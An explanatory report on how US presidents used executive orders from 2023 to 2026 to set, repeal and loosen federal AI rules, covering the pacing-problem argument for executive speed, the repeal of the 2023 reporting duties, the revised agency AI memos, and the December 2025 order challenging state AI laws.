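# Executive orders used to loosen AI rules and to challenge state AI laws

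## Why fast technology is said to need fast executive action

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies, issued without a vote in Congress. Since 2023, presidents have made much of federal AI policy through these orders. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, requiring some AI developers to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in December 2025 he told federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up voluntary pre-release government access to frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Congress passed no comprehensive AI statute in those years.

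Many people who write about AI policy attribute this reliance on the presidency to the technology's speed. They argue that because AI changes quickly and legislatures move slowly, the branch of government that can move quickly should act. This argument is much older than AI, and its best-known versions come from constitutional theory.

### Months and years

Scholars of technology law call the gap between a fast-changing technology and the slower-changing law that governs it the "pacing problem." In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for very capable AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that this gap is unusually hard to close for AI because a new model may have abilities that its developers do not know about at first.

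METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the technology's pace by estimating the length of tasks that the best models can complete about half the time. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. In METR's March 2025 data, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the measurements in January 2026 and found that recent growth was faster. Even at the older rate, the length would grow about elevenfold in two years, for example from one hour to eleven.

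A Congress also lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end of one has to start again in the next. The Congress that opened in January 2025 had passed no general AI law by the November 2026 election. In August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) was hopeful, citing bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill to set up oversight of frontier systems. By mid-September AI companies were asking for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Congress nor the president was in a hurry to provide it. After the election, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that any bill would still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A president who does not want a statute can therefore add to the delay caused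 by the way Congress works.

Even after a law passes, the technology keeps changing and can make it outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 but the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. If SB 1047 had become law, its cost threshold would have been out of date within months, and legislators could have changed it only by passing another bill. An agency with power to define "covered model" could have changed the definition much sooner. The drawback, which Winter and Bullock acknowledge, is that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislators do.

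Presidents can act faster than legislatures. The AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, in April 2026, and Trump signed an order on access to such models in early June.

### The case for a fast executive

Americans who defend a strong presidency usually begin with Alexander Hamilton. Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, one of the newspaper essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, called "energy in the executive" a leading part of the definition of good government. By energy he meant the capacity to act with vigour, and he named four ingredients: a single person in charge, a long enough term, adequate financial support and sufficient powers. The first of these takes up most of the essay. One person, Hamilton wrote, will generally act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any larger number, and each addition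 to the number reduces those qualities. ("Dispatch" here means promptness.)

Hamilton also thought a single executive was safer, because when several people share an office, each can blame the others for a bad measure, and the public cannot tell whom to punish.

But Hamilton did not want the same speed from a legislature. He wrote that quick decisions there do harm more often than good, because disagreement makes members deliberate and restrains the majority, though it may block some useful plans. He was arguing against a plural executive, or one tied to a council, and he left lawmaking to a larger, slower body. A writer who cites him to argue that presidents should act because Congress is slow is extending his argument, since Hamilton saw some of that slowness as a benefit.

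In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law and the institutions it sets up, meaning Congress and the courts, do not meaningfully limit the federal executive in practice, according to a review of the book, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*. They argue that the limits that do matter are political.

Posner and Vermeule worked out much of this reasoning in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, a 2009 article on the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They find the same sequence in both. A highly visible event reveals a danger that most people knew little about. Only experts can judge it, and they disagree. The public wants immediate action. Legislators and judges, aware of how little they understand, see no real alternative to giving the executive more power and hoping for the best.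 Posner and Vermeule take from the German jurist Carl Schmitt the idea that legislatures and courts "come too late" to modern crises, because they base general rules on past experience and events move on before the rules are ready.

Congress can move quickly when it is frightened. It authorised military force one week after the 2001 attacks and passed the Patriot Act, which widened powers of search and surveillance, in late October. In 2008 it took about two weeks to approve the Treasury's request for $700 billion to buy troubled assets, although the House of Representatives voted the first version down. Posner and Vermeule count both cases in their favour, arguing that the executive designed each response and Congress made marginal changes, cutting some powers in 2001 and adding oversight in 2008.

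The review opens with a scene from the 2008 crisis that fits the thesis less well. On September 25, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the chairman of the Federal Reserve told congressional leaders that the central bank had reached the limits of its legal authority. When the meeting broke up in disorder, Paulson got down on one knee and begged the Speaker of the House for legislation, which suggests that law did constrain him.

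Vermeule (2014), in *Optimal Abuse of Power*, extends the argument from crises to ordinary government, where the pacing problem persists. He says the economy and technology plausibly changed faster in 2000 than in 1900, and faster in 1900 than in 1800, and that legislatures cannot adjust policy fast enough to keep up. Congress already has some 20,000 employees and dozens of principal committees, and Vermeule thinks it has little room to add more. As a result, he says, Congress delegates more and more to the executive and to independent agencies, courts defer to the agencies' reading of old statutes, and presidents stretch the powers they already have.

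Vermeule acknowledges that if Congress and the courts loosen their checks on the executive, the country will see more abuse of power, but he argues that it will also get good policies sooner. When the world changes slowly, delaying those policies does little harm, so strict checks are worthwhile. As change speeds up, each month of delay does more harm, and the balance shifts towards looser checks despite the greater risk of abuse. A sensible constitution, on this view, aims for the optimal amount of abuse of power, which is more than the minimum possible. The conclusion holds only if looser checks bring enough good policy to outweigh the added abuse.

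### The argument applied to AI

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in 2023, urged President Biden to declare a national emergency and use war powers over the leading AI companies. It proposed an executive order placing nonvoting, government-paid directors on the boards of firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The directors would see every internal document on AI development and report on risks to national security. The president could act without waiting for Congress, though Congress could override the order, and it would lapse after a year unless renewed.

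In June 2024, Axios (2024) reported on a study of existing executive powers by two policy groups, Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress. It concluded that, with Congress stalled, any real AI regulation in the near future would have to come from the executive branch. The two groups listed tools for the White House, including federal grants and contracts, emergency economic powers, and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over private industry for national defence.

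Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a more careful version of this argument in *The Next Mythos Moments*, published in July. They argued that for many AI risks the realistic course is executive action first and comprehensive legislation later. They thought a major AI bill was unlikely that year and wrote that waiting for one "would be a mistake", since dangers could arrive well before a law took effect and a good law needs preparation in any case. They were especially worried about biological weapons, because vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare than a software patch, which a company can produce within weeks of a warning.

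Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that officials who act fast without preparation will rely on thin evidence and on whichever risks happen to come to their attention, and may swing from neglect to a crackdown. They want the government to use the time before the next surprise to hire technical staff and build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. They also expect Congress to eventually provide money, hiring authority and reporting rules.

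One can accept the pacing problem and still look to Congress. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) argues that government must rethink its role at a speed it rarely achieves, and wants Congress to quickly set up a bipartisan commission, as happened after the Cold War and after September 11.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

How much a president can do quickly depends on what an executive order can legally do. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that an order can announce the executive branch's policy goals and direct its officials and agencies. It is not a statute. It can work quickly because the people who receive it work for the president. An agency can start a review or set up a new office the next day because it already has the power to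 do both.

State governments divide the work in the same way. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which draws on interviews with members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, quotes one member who saw a need for an executive order because they expected no action from the legislature. According to the study, an order that tells agencies to list their AI systems faces fewer legal and drafting tests than a law that gives people a remedy when an AI system harms them. North Carolina would need an act of its General Assembly to let the public sue.

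A president can also revoke earlier orders, including a predecessor's, without anyone's consent. Completed regulations are harder to remove because an agency generally has to go through a new rulemaking to repeal them.

An executive order can bind private companies when it rests on a power Congress has given the president by statute. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, and some conservatives objected that the Act did not give him that power. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Act among the most promising existing powers, along with export controls and federal funding conditions, but concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The Civitas Institute argued in 2026 that the president has no legal basis for requiring models to be vetted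 before release. It cited the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against Harry Truman, who had seized steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers".

A president also cannot use an order to enact a statute or cancel a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or an agency acting under power that Congress gave it. Bullock points out that even the December 2025 order against state AI laws did not claim to preempt any of them. Trump instead directed agencies to use other tools, which differ considerably in legal effect.

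An agency rule, or regulation, binds companies and individuals much as a statute does, and it can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency that power. To issue one, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice, which often takes a year or more. Anyone the rule harms can then challenge it in court.

A policy statement is an agency's published view of how it reads a law. The agency can issue one without the public comment that a rule requires, so the statement does not bind the public or the courts. It can still change behaviour, because companies and states learn from it how the agency plans to act.

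A grant condition is a term that the federal government attaches to money it gives to a state or an institution. A state can keep its law and lose the money, so the condition does not preempt the law, but a state with a small budget may feel it has little choice. Agencies can attach only conditions that Congress has authorised.

Emergency powers let a president do in a crisis what would otherwise need new legislation. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) traces them to authority that presidents claim directly from the Constitution, as Abraham Lincoln did when he blockaded Southern ports, and to statutes in which Congress grants powers in advance. More than 40 declared national emergencies were in force in October 2025, and courts usually defer to the president on emergency matters.

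Rozenshtein, a law professor who studies technology regulation and presidential power, cites these facts as a warning. He says that presidential action is complete before Congress can react, and that competition with China over AI could easily become a permanent emergency that justifies more such action.

Agencies have lost some of the freedom that Vermeule's account depends on. He wrote when courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* had predicted that such a ruling would make it harder for agencies to regulate AI with new rules under old statutes. Brookings describes a related line of decisions, the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency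 needs clear authority from Congress before it settles an issue of vast economic and political importance. These rulings constrain an agency that wants to write a binding rule for AI companies much more than they constrain a president who wants to withdraw an order.

Even people who support a president's executive actions worry about how long those actions will last. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI Action Plan needs support from Congress* praises Trump's urgency in promoting AI but calls executive plans and orders short-term measures unless Congress supplies money and legislation. The Lexington Institute's *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward* prefers statutes because a president can repeal or change an order. Most of the writers who apply the argument for executive speed to AI ask how soon a president could put new safeguards in place, but a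 president might be able to loosen the rules just as quickly.

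## January 2025: the repeal of the federal AI safety order

Most of the 2023 order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private companies by directing the Commerce Department to make developers of very powerful AI models report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Over the following year, his administration reviewed what agencies had done under the order and kept more of it than the repeal might suggest.

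### What developers had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples included making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities.

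A company may not know before training whether a model will have such abilities, but it can estimate how much computing the training will take. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, a speed at which a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

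Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from intruders. They also had to state who owned and held the model's weights, the parameters needed to copy the model, and hand over the results of red-team tests, which deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for these tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to replicate itself. Section 4.2 required companies to disclose this information, but not to pass a test, obtain a licence or delay a release.

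Biden based section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that worries about wider social harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, motivated the order, while the reporting duty rested on a Cold War defence law. The Commerce Department later argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI models, so the government needed to know for defence purposes how reliable and secure those models were and whether an enemy could misuse them.

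The Commerce Department met its deadline. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

### The rule that Commerce did not finish

The survey collected information once. In September 2024, the Bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register to make reporting regular, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to email the Bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any very large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven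 quarters.

Few companies would have had to do any of this. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It expected the paperwork to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two and a half full-time employees.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office just over three months later, so the regular reporting system never took effect. Commerce does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal either.

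### What ended on the day of signing

Trump's first January order was Executive Order 14148. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the 2023 AI order 59th among 78 revoked actions, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions related to the West Bank. The opening section attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no reason that concerns AI.

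When Trump revoked the order, Commerce was no longer required to collect reports from AI developers. Because the department had not finished its rule, no regulation required companies to keep sending them either. Commerce still had the power to request reports, because the Defense Production Act remained law and Trump had not revoked the 2012 order that delegates the relevant powers to the department.

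Much else was still in place on January 21. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains that the repeal nullified the 2023 order without dealing with the actions agencies had already taken under it. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. A national emergency over cyberattacks, dating from 2015, also remained in effect, as Trump wrote when the White House notified Congress of the repeal in March 2025. Biden had relied on that emergency in another part of section 4.2, which told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

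### What the second order sent for review

Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed on January 23. It made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security were to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order and identify any that obstructed that goal. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If an agency could not finish immediately, it was to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

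Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

The January 23 order gave the reasons that the January 20 order had left out. It described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump used stronger language in the December order on state laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), where he called the 2023 order his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

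Applied to the reporting duty, that description is hard to reconcile with Commerce's estimate of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 very large companies. Neither January order named a project that the duty had delayed. A defender of the repeal could answer that the duty was a first step, since Commerce could change the thresholds without asking Congress and could have used the reports to justify stricter rules. The 2023 order also covered much more than reporting, so the estimate for one section does not measure the burden of the whole order.

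The case for keeping the reports was that the government needed to know about dangerous abilities before it could respond to them. Commerce made this argument in 2024 when it sought companies' test results on biological weapons and cyberattacks to judge whether the country needed new defences. Trump repealed the order without answering the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later found that some tasks in his June 2026 order on frontier models were similar to those in the order he had revoked.

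### New rules for the government's own AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its main replacement memo on April 3, 2025, ten days late. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by budget director Vought (2025), directed agencies to adopt AI faster and cut "bureaucratic restrictions". It also kept a set of minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI", meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that cannot meet the safeguards must stop using the system.

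These rules bind federal agencies and apply to private companies only through contracts. They still affect many people, because agencies use AI in health care, benefits and law enforcement. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* reports more than 1,700 federal uses of AI in 2024, 227 of which agencies marked as high impact.

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compared the safeguards in the two memos. The main differences were these:

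| Safeguard | Biden memo (2024) | Trump memo (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Covers intended use, risks and quality of data | Adds expected benefits, costs and a signature accepting the risk |
| Independent review | By the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Notice to the public | Mandatory, in plain language | Agencies encouraged to consult users and the public |
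| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | Agencies must document possible effects on civil rights |
| Choice for individuals | Right to opt out of some AI decisions | No opt-out; remedies or appeals afterwards |
| Small pilot projects | No special exemption | Exempt from the full safeguards under certain conditions |

Readers of the memos disagreed about how much they changed. In May 2025 Brookings found the continuity "more striking than the change", since the new memos kept chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses, testing before deployment and human oversight. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* was more critical, noting that the Biden policy had made agencies ensure that their vendors kept assessing risks and ran adversarial tests, whereas the new one mentioned civil rights compliance, expected agencies to keep the right to run evaluations, and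 required little else. Langevin worried most about agencies' discretion. Large departments can build their own review systems, but the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedures, although its tools affect people with little power to object.

FedScoop reported that the memo also gave agencies another year to document their safeguards, although they were already supposed to have stopped using non-compliant systems in December 2024. The new cut-off was April 2026.

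The safeguards survived partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020, as Vought noted, required the budget office to issue a memo of this kind, so the administration could rewrite the policy but not drop it. The reporting duty lacked this protection because the Defense Production Act allows a president to demand information from companies but does not require it. Politics may also have mattered, since Trump had signed an order on trustworthy federal use of AI in 2020, and the new memo builds on it.

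### The AI Safety Institute under a new name

Soon after Biden signed the 2023 order, the Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models and develop testing methods. The institute could not compel companies to submit models, so it relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and stay inside NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center's tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assessing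 foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses, and resisting "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the change continued the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, saw the emphasis shifting from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the centre was supposed to hold AI systems to national security standards without letting those standards limit anyone.

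After the repeal, the government could still test frontier models with the developers' cooperation. But it could no longer use section 4.2 to demand a developer's own red-team results, so a company could decline to share a worrying result with the centre.

### The Action Plan and the Rytr case

The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a strategy in which the federal government drives AI development, focused on deregulation, faster permits, procurement and export controls. The plan also extended the review of old measures to ones that were not taken under the 2023 order. It instructed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI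 innovation".

The first order the FTC cancelled was against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, the FTC had accused Rytr of offering a tool that could produce large numbers of detailed customer reviews with no regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC approved an order banning it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC cancelled the ban on December 22, 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identified this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

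The FTC gave its reasons in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The 2024 complaint alleged that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive people. Courts accept that theory when a seller supplies deceptive marketing material, sells a product that is deceptive by its nature, or knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that the complaint met none of these conditions. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had posted them or that Rytr knew of any fraud. The complaint also called the service unfair to consumers, which requires a likely and substantial injury, and the FTC found that it had not shown one. The commissioners who brought the case, by contrast, had asserted that the product had little or no legitimate use.

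It is hard to tell how much the president's policy contributed to this outcome. The FTC cited both the January 23 order and the Action Plan. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made much the same legal argument as a dissenting commissioner in September 2024, and he might have cancelled the Rytr order without any instruction. He and one colleague were the only commissioners named on the new decision. They also needed legal authority that no executive order could give them, which came from the FTC Act. The act lets the commission reopen an order when the public interest requires it. The commission must normally give the company 30 days to respond first, but Rytr waived that step because it wanted the ban lifted.

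### What a finished rule would have changed

Because the reporting duty depended on an executive order, Trump could end it in a day. If Commerce had finished its 2024 rule, companies would have had a separate duty to report under federal regulations, which the January 20 order would not have ended. Two other Biden-era Commerce rules suggest what would have happened next.

On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced computer chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Most companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the department, now under Trump, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

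A year later the rule was still law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the rule would remain in effect until Commerce completed a new rulemaking to remove it, which Commerce had not taken the necessary steps to do. GAO also decided that the refusal to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce disagreed, describing the announcement as a statement of how it would use its discretion. GAO cannot make Commerce enforce the rule, but its finding matters to exporters. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their sales against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

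The same could have happened to an AI reporting rule. Commerce might have stopped enforcing it within months, and companies might have stopped sending reports. But the companies would have taken some legal risk, and the department would have had to defend its decision to Congress. In January 2026 GAO reached a similar conclusion about the regulator of credit unions, which had used a press statement to drop a requirement that some credit unions report their income from overdraft fees. Commerce would have been doing much the same thing if it had tried to end AI reporting by press release.

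Commerce could also have rescinded the AI reporting rule by issuing a new rule. Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how the same Bureau rescinded a Biden-era rule that required new licences for exports of guns and ammunition. The final rule, published and effective on September 30, 2025, responded to public comments on the earlier rule and rescinded it in full. That was a little over eight months after Trump took office. Congress might have acted sooner, because the Congressional Review Act gives it a special procedure for cancelling recent rules. If the AI reporting rule had lasted as long as the firearms rule, companies above the threshold would still have had to send the government notifications on April 15 and July 15, 2025.

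## December 2025: the order against state AI laws

In 2025, Congress twice declined to stop states from regulating AI. On December 11, days after the second attempt failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws.

### What Congress had already decided

Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws through the 2025 tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. On May 22, the House passed a version that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. Republican leaders used the budget process because it lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. Provisions passed this way must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants.

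Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the bill used $500 million in new money to control the $42.45 billion already in the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme. She argued that the Commerce Department could withdraw grants it had already committed and attach the moratorium as a condition when it committed them again. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, maintained that the condition covered only the new money.

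In the final days, the sponsors shortened the moratorium to five years and, as Bullock notes, tried to exempt state laws on "child online safety". The compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

By November Trump was calling for another attempt to preempt state AI laws, saying the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On November 19 Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to block enforcement of these laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but their leaders left it out in early December. A draft of Trump's order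 also leaked on November 19, so the White House had prepared its alternative before Republican leaders left the language out of the bill.

The Senate rejected the moratorium 40 days after the House passed it, so this history does not fit the usual argument for executive speed, that Congress cannot decide in time. The Supreme Court's 1952 steel case was decided partly on a similar fact. Five years before Truman seized the mills, Congress had declined to give presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes, and several justices counted that against him. Trump's order is easier to defend than Truman's because it does not claim a power to suspend state laws. Its threat to withhold broadband money is the part closest to what the Senate removed.

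Supporters of the order can read the July vote more narrowly, as a rejection of a long ban with no federal standard, and argue that some senators might accept a better deal. Trump presented the order as a temporary measure to check the most onerous state laws "until such a national standard exists". But Congress had also chosen to leave state laws alone in the meantime.

### The order's instructions

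The White House text is short, at just under 1,400 words. After a statement of purpose and a one-sentence policy, it gives these instructions:

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline | Legal basis named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, existing federal regulations, or any other ground the Attorney General finds |
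| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | The statute setting out the duties of Commerce's telecommunications office |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband money | March 11, 2026 | The statute that created the BEAD programme |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Determine whether they can put similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None | None |
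| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list appears | None |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | The FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices |
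| 8 | The president's advisers on AI and on science | Write a legislative proposal for Congress | None | None |

The broadband money in section 5(a) is what the order calls "non-deployment funds", about $21 billion left over after the planned network building.

Trump did not define "onerous". Commerce had to compare each state law with the order's policy of seeking AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. It could also name state laws it thought helped innovation.

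Trump cited only one state law as an example in the order, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." He wrote that it might force models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. He also objected more generally that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws regulate conduct outside the state's borders.

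Much of the plan depended on the Commerce list. A state would lose broadband money only if the list included one of its laws, and the FCC's 90 days would begin only when Commerce published it. Agencies reviewing their grants also had to consider the laws Commerce named, though they could consider others. The Task Force could sue without waiting for the list. Even so, Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* said the Task Force had not yet sued anyone partly because Commerce was expected to act first.

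Under Section 5(b), an agency could also ask a state that already had an objectionable law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it for as long as the grant lasted. The law would stay on the books but have no practical effect during that time.

### Why every state law stayed in force

The order did not invalidate any state AI law. The Task Force can ask a federal judge to block a law, but the state can go on enforcing it unless the judge agrees. The Commerce list would be a federal department's opinion, and the advisers' proposal would need to pass Congress. The grant conditions and the FTC's policy statement would also leave the laws in place.

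The FCC's task comes closest to actual preemption because it could lead to a binding rule. But Trump told the commission only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a standard. The commission would still have to write a rule and show that Congress has given it authority over AI models.

Trump could not fill these gaps by giving agencies more authority. Under Section 9, agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which leaves them with the powers they had before. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how EPIC contested each later federal move.

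However, a state that fears a lawsuit or the loss of a grant may repeal its AI law, weaken it or stop enforcing it, and legislators elsewhere may decide not to copy it. An order of this kind works mainly by changing what states expect to happen, so its threats have to be believable.

### What changed after the leak

The November draft and the signed order contain nearly the same instructions. The main differences are in the statement of purpose, which Bullock compared line by line. The draft criticised Colorado's law and California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to write and publish safety protocols. It called the suspicion that AI might pose a catastrophic risk "purely speculative" and attributed such laws to people using fear to win regulation in their favour. The signed order still criticises Colorado's law but does not mention SB 53, catastrophic risk or the motives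 of people who want regulation.

Bullock thought the change slightly improved SB 53's prospects, making it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the administration would target the law. But nothing in the final text stops Commerce from putting SB 53 on the list or the Task Force from suing California over it.

The White House also added a reference to children. Under section 8, the proposal to Congress must not preempt lawful state measures on child safety, on data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the Task Force can still sue over a state's child-safety law, and an agency can still count that law against the state when it awards grants. Many readers wrongly took the child-safety exception to cover the whole order.

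The administration may not challenge every state AI law. The White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. But the order does not contain that promise, and Bullock notes that the category is hard to define. A state could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes most to focus on children.

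### What the agencies delivered

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the Justice Department's Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. This was the easiest of the tasks because she could reorganise her own staff without anyone else's agreement. The Task Force's first major case, over Colorado's law, came that spring.

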